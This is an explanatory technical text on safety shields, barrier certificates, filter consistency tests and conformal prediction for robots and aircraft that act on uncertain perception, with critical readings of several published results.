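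The same distinction matters for robust POMDPs, whose probabilities are known only to lie in some set. The agent plans against an imaginary opponent, "nature", that picks the worst probabilities from the set. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two cases with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind makes the probability change over time.

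When the state is visible and nature can choose each probability independently, an earlier theorem shows that the agent can guarantee the same best reward whether the probabilities stay constant or can change during a run, at least for finite or discounted runs. Bovy and colleagues prove that the difference can matter under partial observability. In their example, the agent can guarantee 66.7 if the probabilities are constant but only 65.5 if they can change, because nature can then react to what has already happened.

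Whether nature chooses before or after the agent acts can also matter. In another of their examples, this changes the guaranteed reward from 150 to 30. Two later papers, *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) and *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), let nature choose new probabilities at every step and relate the resulting problems to two-player games.

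Scarbro and Mangal also allow the rates to change. The guarantee then covers both constant and changing rates, and the shield has to store only the current set of beliefs, not the whole history. On TaxiNet, they estimated how much unnecessary caution the shield adds by comparing its worst-case score for each action with the lowest score among sampled beliefs. The shield's score was lower by an average of 0.048 when the sampled rates could change and 0.063 when they stayed constant. These differences can overstate the unnecessary caution because the samples may have missed the worst beliefs.

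Allowing the error rate to change also covers some errors that share a cause, as long as the rate given everything that has happened so far stays inside the interval. The sheet of glass that the corridor detector misses every time violates this condition, because after the first miss the next one is certain.

### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem guarantees that if the true rates lie inside the intervals, then whenever the shield admits an action, $\Omega$ would allow that action in the true state with probability at least $\beta$. This guarantee applies to the real system and no longer requires exact observation probabilities. It still requires exact transition probabilities, a complete list of states and an initial set that contains the correct prior.

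The second theorem extends this to a run of $H$ steps. Let $C$ be a set of safe states, and suppose that any action $\Omega$ allows in $C$ keeps the system in $C$ for the next step with probability at least $\gamma$. If the system starts in $C$ and takes only admitted actions, then

$$\Pr(\text{the system stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H$$

This holds with a confidence of $\lambda$, the probability that the training data produce intervals containing all the true rates.

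The bound shrinks quickly with the number of steps. In all four of Scarbro and Mangal's test tasks, $\gamma$ is 1. Over TaxiNet's 20 steps, a threshold of 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe, a threshold of 0.90 guarantees 12%, and one of 0.85 guarantees 4%. A 99% guarantee would need a threshold of about 0.9995. In simulation, the set-based shield with a threshold of 0.95 avoided failure in 66% of runs, well above the guaranteed 36%.

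The proof multiplies the chances of staying safe at each step, given that the run has been safe so far. But the bound can be wrong because the factor $\beta$ comes from the first theorem, which covers all runs with the same actions and labels, including those that have already left $C$.

For example, suppose a drone flies over ten fields in a row, and exactly one of them is a no-fly zone. Each field is equally likely to be the zone, and the drone gets no information about which one it is. Before every crossing, the next field is permitted with probability 0.9, so a shield with that threshold allows all ten crossings. Every run therefore crosses the zone, even though the formula gives a lower bound of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, on the share of runs that avoid it.

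The proof does work if leaving $C$ is permanent and $\Omega$ allows nothing outside $C$. Runs that have already failed then count against every later action, so excluding them can only raise the probability. In the drone's case, the score would fall to 0.8 before the second field, and the shield would block the crossing. A benchmark with a permanent failure state, such as TaxiNet, meets the condition if every other state belongs to $C$.

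### Results on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shields with agents trained by reinforcement learning. When a shield blocked the agent's choice, the program randomly picked an action the shield allowed. The agent has to cross a grid in Obstacle, balance a pole on a cart in CartPole, and avoid both obstacles and running out of fuel in Refuel.

The table compares four shields. Each cell gives the share of 200 runs that failed, then the share that got stuck. The simulated error rates were drawn at random from the intervals. The sampled version tracks up to 500 beliefs instead of bounding the whole set, so it can miss the worst belief and has no guarantee.

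| Task (states, labels) | Single belief | Set of beliefs | Sampled beliefs | Support shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (16, 16) | 35.5%, 15.5% | 25.5%, 21.5% | 26.5%, 26.5% | 9%, 91% |
| Obstacle (50, 3) | 16%, 52.5% | 5.5%, 80.5% | 8.5%, 86% | 1%, 99% |
| CartPole (82, 82) | 1.5%, 0% | too slow | 0.5%, 0% | 1.5%, 0% |
| Refuel (344, 29) | 0%, 84% | too slow | 0%, 100% | too many supports |

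In Obstacle, the set-based shield cut failures by about two thirds, but the share of runs that finished safely also fell, from 31.5% to 14%. Obstacle has only three labels for 50 states, so the agent is often unsure where it is. In CartPole, one label nearly identifies the state, and the choice of shield makes little difference.

The support shield, which requires an action to be safe in every possible state, had no winning region on TaxiNet. It left 91% of runs stuck, and the other 9% failed. The failures are odd because a shield with no winning region should not have allowed any actions.

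The advantage on TaxiNet is less certain than the table suggests. For each shield, the table uses the threshold that gave the fewest failures in these same runs, so every shield looks somewhat better than it would in new runs. In a separate TaxiNet test, Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the intervals and chose error rates meant to cause failures. The lowest failure rates were 27% for the set-based shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. The set-based shield got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

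If the designer instead picks the threshold that gives the most safe finishes, the single-belief shield does better on both tasks. With it, the agent finished safely in 63% of TaxiNet runs, compared with 53% for the set-based shield, and in 42% of Obstacle runs, compared with 31%. The better choice depends on whether a stuck agent can stop and wait for help, as a taxiing aircraft can but an aircraft in flight cannot.

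Computing time limits the method to small models. On TaxiNet, one decision took 83 milliseconds with the set-based shield, 21 with the sampled version and about 0.01 with a single belief. The set-based shield must solve at least two linear programs per state after every label, and it was too slow to run on CartPole or Refuel.

### Certificates for uncertain probabilities

The interval shield assumes exact transition probabilities. Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*, allow intervals for those too, as well as a whole set of priors. Their barrier certificate works like the one for POMDPs with known probabilities, except that it must never increase under any probabilities $\theta$ in the permitted set $\Theta$:

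$$B\big(t, f_a(b,\theta,o)\big) \le B(t-1,b) \quad \text{for every } a,\ o,\ b \text{ and } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $f_a$ is Bayes' rule for action $a$. The condition applies separately at each step, so it also covers probabilities that change over time. The designer no longer needs exact probabilities or a known prior, but must assume that the intervals contain the true probabilities and that the set of priors contains the true prior.

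Like other barrier certificates, this one is checked in advance and covers a single chosen time, so bounding the risk over a whole run would require a certificate for every step and a way to add up the risks.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that uses a noisy sensor to tell which of two rocks is worth sampling. They looked for a lower bound on the rover's belief in the correct answer after ten steps. Polynomials of degree one, two and three gave bounds of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.57, and a separate model checker computed a worst case of 0.61. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the theorem, which covers every sequence of readings, because a run of wrong readings should leave the rover with a low belief in the correct answer.

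### Barriers with a bounded error

Another approach drops the probabilities and assumes a hard limit on the estimation error. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the barrier condition enough to cover every state within a distance $\epsilon$ of the estimate. For the robot that approaches a wall at the 2-metre mark, with an estimated position of $\hat x$, the speed limit becomes

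$$u \le 2 - \hat x - \epsilon$$

A robot whose distance estimate is off by at most 0.4 metres may approach a wall at 0.6 metres per second when it estimates that the wall is 1 metre away. It stops when the estimate falls to 0.4 metres, so it cannot go through the wall even if the error is at its maximum.

Cosner and colleagues tested this on a Segway that had to stay behind a line 2 metres ahead. In simulation, the position estimate was always 0.4 metres short. With an ordinary barrier, the Segway crossed the line after 3 seconds while its estimated position was still on the safe side. A real Segway that estimated its position with a camera did the same after 6.7 seconds. The robust barrier kept the Segway behind the line in both tests.

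This proof holds for any error distribution, provided the error never exceeds $\epsilon$. Once a larger error occurs, the guarantee no longer applies. The researchers chose a limit of 0.4 metres by comparing the camera's estimates with more accurate measurements, so the limit is only as reliable as those comparisons.

A large error limit can also force a robot to stop near an obstacle. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, divide earlier methods into two groups. Some add a margin at the estimated state and tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Others look for one command that is safe in every possible state. With these methods, if the robot cannot tell whether an obstacle is slightly to its left or slightly to its right, it may have to stop because steering either way could be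 unsafe.

As a compromise, Rober and colleagues propose a filter that uses the worst case for the part of the barrier condition that does not depend on the command, but uses the estimated state to choose which way to steer. The filter then calculates how much worse the chosen command could be in another possible state. If the spare margin covers the difference, the filter certifies the command as safe. Otherwise, it gives no guarantee for that command.

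They also trained a neural network to imitate this filter but act less cautiously. The network has no safety guarantee, but it guided a four-legged robot through a field of obstacles where an ordinary barrier function led to a collision. Both versions still need a known limit on the error.

### Limits that hold for nearby distributions

A distributionally robust chance constraint keeps the probability of failure within a limit for every distribution close to the estimated one. The designer has to choose how to measure closeness and how large a distance from the estimate to guard against.

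Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Two distributions are within a distance $r$ if one can be turned into the other without moving any probability further than $r$. Let $H$ be the smallest safety margin during a simulated run, negative if the run fails, and let $L$ be the most that $H$ can change per unit of change in the noise. For every distribution $Q$ within $r$ of the estimate $\hat P$,

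$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(H < 0) \le \Pr\nolimits_{\hat P}(H \le L r)$$

The filter can therefore simulate from the estimated distribution and count near misses as failures. For the robot near the wall, $L$ is 1, so the required margin grows by $r$. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a 1% limit and a radius $r$ of 0.1 metres, the margin grows from 0.70 to 0.80 metres.

In their first test, a simulated vehicle had its exact position but only noisy measurements of two obstacles. At each step, the filter searched for the latest moment at which the vehicle could still switch to a backup controller and stay within the risk limit. The vehicle was safe in 24 of 25 runs, while four other methods were safe in between 1 and 7. For two of those methods, the researchers counted a run as unsafe if the controller's optimisation had no solution.

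In that test, the true distribution was within the assumed radius by construction. In a second test, with a simulated racing car, it was outside the radius, which was only 0.25, because the filter's simulations ignored errors of up to 2 metres in the measured edge of the track. The filter still raised the share of safe half-laps from 76% to 92%, but the theorem does not explain that result. Cherenson and colleagues say that a designer who does not know the radius can treat it as a tuning parameter. The probability limit is then no longer proven. They also note that the guarantee applies to each check separately, so a limit for a whole run would need stricter settings.

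No finite radius of this kind covers the earlier example, in which 2% of the robot's position errors come from a curve five times as wide, because the gap between the two distributions exceeds any fixed distance far enough into the tails. *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) instead uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move on average. In the example, that is only about 2 centimetres.

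Covering every distribution within 2 centimetres on average requires a large margin, however, because in the worst one a small amount of probability may be moved a long way. With a 1% limit, the robot would have to stay about 2.7 metres from the wall, whereas 0.8 metres would be enough if the designer knew the true mixture of errors. With a 0.1% limit, the robust margin would be about 20 metres.

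The paper relates the radius to the number of samples, since a distribution estimated from more data is likely to be closer to the true one. The designer can therefore choose the radius from data, provided the samples come from the conditions in which the robot will operate.

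## Can tests on data show that the belief is trustworthy?

An interval, an error limit or a radius protects a shield only if it is large enough to cover the errors that occur. Designers can test this by comparing the belief with the true state, where they know it, or with the sensor readings.

### Two checks on a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter reports an estimate $\hat x$ and a covariance $P$, which states how large the estimate's errors should be. An engineer who knows the true state $x$ can check the covariance with the normalised estimation error squared (NEES):

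$$\text{NEES} = (x-\hat x)^T P^{-1} (x-\hat x)$$

Without the true state, the engineer can still compare each reading $z$ with the reading $\hat z$ that the filter predicted. The difference is called the innovation, and the filter computes a covariance $S$ for it. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is

$$\text{NIS} = (z-\hat z)^T S^{-1} (z-\hat z)$$

If the filter's model is right, the average NEES equals the number of state variables and the average NIS equals the number of measured quantities. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains that a higher average means the filter is overconfident and a lower one means it is underconfident. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the NEES requires a simulation or an external measuring system, while a robot can compute the NIS from its own readings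 as it works.

Suppose a filter gives a standard deviation of 0.3 metres for a robot's position, and the estimate is off by 0.6 metres. The NEES is $(0.6/0.3)^2 = 4$, while its expected value is 1. A correct filter produces a value that high about 5% of the time, so one such error is weak evidence that the filter is wrong. Engineers therefore average over many runs. For a correct filter with four state variables and 50 independent runs, the average should fall between 3.25 and 4.82 in 95% of tests.

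The average NEES can be right even when the frequency of rare errors is wrong. In the earlier robot example, position errors come from a curve five times as wide in 2% of cases. If the filter's standard deviation matches the overall spread, the NEES averages exactly 1, but with a 0.1% risk limit, the real risk at the edge of the safe set is about 0.46%.

### Errors that the readings do not reveal

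The NIS tests only how well the filter predicts its own readings. Suppose a robot stands still, and its position sensor has a random error of 0.3 metres but also always reads 0.4 metres short. After 36 readings, the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. Each new reading agrees with the earlier ones because they are all short by the same amount, so the NIS averages 1, as it should, but the NEES averages about 65. With a 1% limit, a belief barrier would keep a margin of 0.12 metres, although the error is about 0.4 metres.

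Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026) found a similar error when they tracked a simulated drone by the echoes of 5G phone signals (*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*). Their basic filter estimates four quantities, the drone's position and velocity in the horizontal plane, from three measured ones. The NIS averaged 0.55 instead of the expected 3, which suggests an underconfident filter. But the NEES averaged 23.29 instead of the expected 4, so the filter was badly overconfident. An engineer who had only the NIS might have lowered the assumed sensor noise, which would have made the overconfidence worse.

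Gurung and colleagues attribute this partly to range readings that were consistently about 8 metres off, with a spread of only 2.3 metres, and partly to the filter's simplified model of the drone's motion and height. Readings from one transmitter and one receiver cannot determine the height, so the filter assumes 55 metres, which happened to be correct in this test. Even the NEES would not directly measure an error in the height, because height is not among the filter's four variables. A second transmitter, or a receiver with antennas at different heights, lets the tracker estimate it.

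If some part of the state doesn't affect the readings, as the temperature of the wax doesn't affect the colour images, tests on the readings alone can't find an error in the belief about that part.

The NIS test can also pass a filter whose state estimate is too uncertain to be useful. *Stiffness-Aware Decentralized Dynamic State Estimation for Inverter-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) describes a case in which numerical errors caused this.

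### Tests on readings that the filter has already sorted

Many trackers discard readings that are far from the prediction, since these may be false alarms. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that this lowers the average NIS of the remaining readings even when the filter is correct. With one measured quantity and a cut-off meant to keep 95% of readings, the average is 0.76 instead of 1.

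Discarding readings beyond a cut-off can hide a filter's overconfidence. If the real innovations are spread about 1.45 times as widely as the filter assumes, the remaining readings have an average NIS of almost exactly 1. That is the usual reference value, so an engineer who relied on it would pass the filter. For each cut-off, Or gives a corrected reference value. Counting the discarded readings also helps, because this filter would discard nearly 18% of all readings instead of the expected 5%.

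### Conformal prediction

These checks show whether the stated uncertainty is plausible, but they do not correct it. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to build a set of states that contains the true one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a shield for the taxiing aircraft.

Suppose the aircraft can be left of the centre line, on it or right of it, and a neural network uses a camera image to assign a probability to each position. The designer has 99 images with known positions, none of them used in training, and wants the set of predicted positions to contain the true one 90% of the time.

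1. For each held-out image, the program computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the network gave to the true position.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.85.
3. For a new image, the set contains every position whose score is at most 0.85, which means every position with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.05 for "left", 0.70 for "on the line" and 0.25 for "right", the set is {on the line, right}. The shield then applies an ordinary shield $\Omega$ for visible states to every state in the set $C$ and admits only the actions that all of them allow:

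$$\Omega_C = \bigcap_{s \in C} \Omega(s)$$

If $\Omega$ forbids steering right when the aircraft is already on the right, the conformal shield forbids it here too, although the aircraft is probably on the line.

If the new image resembles the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The 90% rate holds however inaccurate the network's probabilities are, but a poor network produces larger sets, which make the shield block more actions.

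### How a shield can break the guarantee

The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning every order of the held-out cases and the new case is equally likely. A shield can violate this assumption by changing which states the agent visits.

Suppose the sets contain the true position in 99% of cases near the centre line but only 60% near the edge of the taxiway. If 5% of the calibration images come from near the edge, overall coverage is about 97%. If the shielded aircraft then spends half its time near the edge, coverage falls to about 80%, even though the camera and the network have not changed.

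Scarbro and colleagues say in their abstract that their shield provides safety guarantees at run time, but they leave the proof of even a one-step guarantee to future work. They calibrated on images from a simulated robot placed at random on a taxiway, and they acknowledge that a shielded robot would see a different mix of states. They suggest collecting new data with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating. Binny proposes a similar loop, which raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods in simulations with two or three interacting agents.

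Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the shield. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction to handle changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms. The basic idea is to aim for more coverage than the designer needs. If the new distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.03 from the old one, coverage falls by at most three percentage points, so a designer who needs 95% can calibrate for 98%. The designer again needs a limit on the size of the change, which the old data cannot provide.

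### Average coverage and dangerous cases

Even with exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average. In the taxiway example, the sets contained the true position 97% of the time during calibration but missed it 40% of the time near the edge, where a wrong turn does the most harm.

A designer can calibrate separately for each true state. Coverage then holds for each state however often the agent visits it, as long as the state keeps producing the same kinds of images. But this takes far more data. A coverage rate of 99.5% requires at least 199 held-out images of every state, because with fewer, no score is high enough to use as the cut-off. Scarbro and colleagues had about 825 calibration images for 15 states, or 55 each on average.

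Coverage among admitted actions can also be much worse than coverage overall. Suppose the sets contain the true state 95% of the time, but 80% of them are so large that the shield blocks every action, and these large sets always contain the true state. All the misses then fall in the other 20%, so a quarter of the admitted actions rely on a set that leaves out the true state. The shield is more permissive when the set is small, whether the image was clear or the network was confidently wrong.

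### The TaxiNet comparison

Scarbro and Mangal compared the conformal shield with their belief-based shields on TaxiNet, the simulated taxiing task. All the shields used the network outputs from the earlier conformal study, so the results differ from those in the previous section. For the belief-based shields, the table uses the threshold that gave the fewest failures.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
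|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Set of beliefs from intervals | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The strictest conformal shield had the fewest failures, but mainly because it stopped most runs. Among runs that were not stopped, 86% failed with this shield, compared with 59% with the interval shield and 55% with the single belief. This comparison somewhat understates the conformal shield's benefit, because some of the runs it stopped would otherwise have failed. If stopping is harmless, its low failure rate is an advantage, but the aircraft reached the end of its route in only 2% of runs, too few for the shield to be of much use.

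Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to the conformal shield ignoring both history and probabilities. It treats each image as though it were the first, and a barely plausible state in the set can block an action just as a very likely one can. A shield over beliefs can use earlier images to rule such a state out or give it little weight.

The experiment does not test exchangeability, because the simulator drew the network's outputs from fixed tables for each true state and the comparison assumes no shift in conditions. The differences between shields are also uncertain. The paper reports 200 runs for every shield, but the published error ranges for the belief-based shields match 100 runs.

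### Adapting the sets during use

A robot can keep adjusting its sets as it sees how often they fail, instead of calibrating them once. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the support shield this way for a robot that moves among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps. The shield draws a circle around each prediction, adds a safety buffer and treats the whole area as an obstacle. It then works backwards from the third step to find the supports from which the robot can avoid all these areas.

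The radius of each circle comes from the last 30 prediction errors. The program takes the error at rank $\lceil 31(1-\lambda_t) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, and updates $\lambda$ after every step:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \alpha(\delta - m_{t-1})$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $m_{t-1}$ is 1 if the previous error exceeded its radius and 0 if not. A lower $\lambda$ gives a larger circle. With a 5% target, one miss lowers $\lambda$ 19 times as much as one success raises it.

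Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this does not need exchangeability. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{\text{misses}}{T} = \delta + \frac{\lambda_0 - \lambda_T}{\alpha T} \le \delta + \frac{\lambda_0 + \alpha}{\alpha T}$$

The inequality holds because $\lambda$ cannot fall far below zero. Once it is negative, the circle covers everything, so no further misses can occur. The extra term shrinks as the run gets longer, so the long-run share of misses is at most $\delta$, however the pedestrians behave.

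The bound takes a long time to become useful. Sheng and colleagues use a step size of 0.0008. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.05, the bound guarantees nothing for the first 66 steps, about 31% coverage after 100 steps, and 90% only after 1,270. The adjustment is also slow. Starting from the value of $\lambda$ in the paper's worked example, the program would choose a different rank only after about 23 misses in a row. Until then, the circles grow only because the list of recent errors changes.

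A long-run average also does not guarantee accuracy at any particular step. If pedestrians come close to the robot in only 5% of steps, the predictions could be wrong in all of those steps and still be right 95% of the time overall. One passage in the paper states the 95% rate for each step, but the proof supports only the average. The paper's measure of safety also weights the robot's possible positions by the robot's own belief, so the guarantee does not cover errors in that belief. In the worst case, the bound holds only because the circles grow until they block every action.

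The experiments replayed recordings of real pedestrians in three places, with 35 to 200 people and 100 runs per setting. The robot kept the required distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time, which met the 95% target in all nine settings. The same shield without the conformal circles missed the target in five of the nine.

These figures are shares of time rather than of runs. In the most crowded setting, the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.25, while the required distance was 0.5 grid cells. If both figures use the same unit, a typical run broke the rule at some point. The experiments also leave out how pedestrians would react to the robot, because the pedestrians' movements were recorded.

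### What to do when a check fails

A robot that monitors its NIS needs an alarm level, and a higher level gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Suppose the robot takes 20 readings a second of a single quantity. If the NIS of a correct filter exceeds the level once in 20 readings, there is a false alarm every second on average. Raising the level so that this happens once in a million readings reduces false alarms to about one every 14 hours. But if the real innovations are then twice as large as the filter assumes, the alarm takes three and a half seconds on average to go off, and a car at 20 metres per second covers 70 metres in that time.

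When the shield blocks every action, Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the system take another reading, halt or alert a human operator. They also regard getting stuck as an early warning that continuing to operate autonomously is risky, and recommend measuring how often it happens before deployment. The system can respond in the same ways to an NIS alarm. It can also switch to a stricter filter, as a car can when it meets someone outside the trusted inference region.

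Each of these responses can fail. Taking another reading does not help if its error has the same cause as the last one's. Stopping is safe on an empty taxiway but not on a railway crossing. Handing control to a human takes time and requires that person to be attentive, and the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was looking down before the crash. A stricter filter that uses the same belief is subject to the same errors and may block every action that would get the system out of danger.

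The designer therefore has to plan the fallback before the system needs it. One way is to allow an action only if some fallback will remain safe whatever the next reading is, even if the belief is wrong. A taxiing aircraft can meet this condition by moving slowly enough to stop within the stretch of taxiway known to be clear. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and it needs position information to land, so its fallback has to include a second source of that information whose errors have different causes from the first's.
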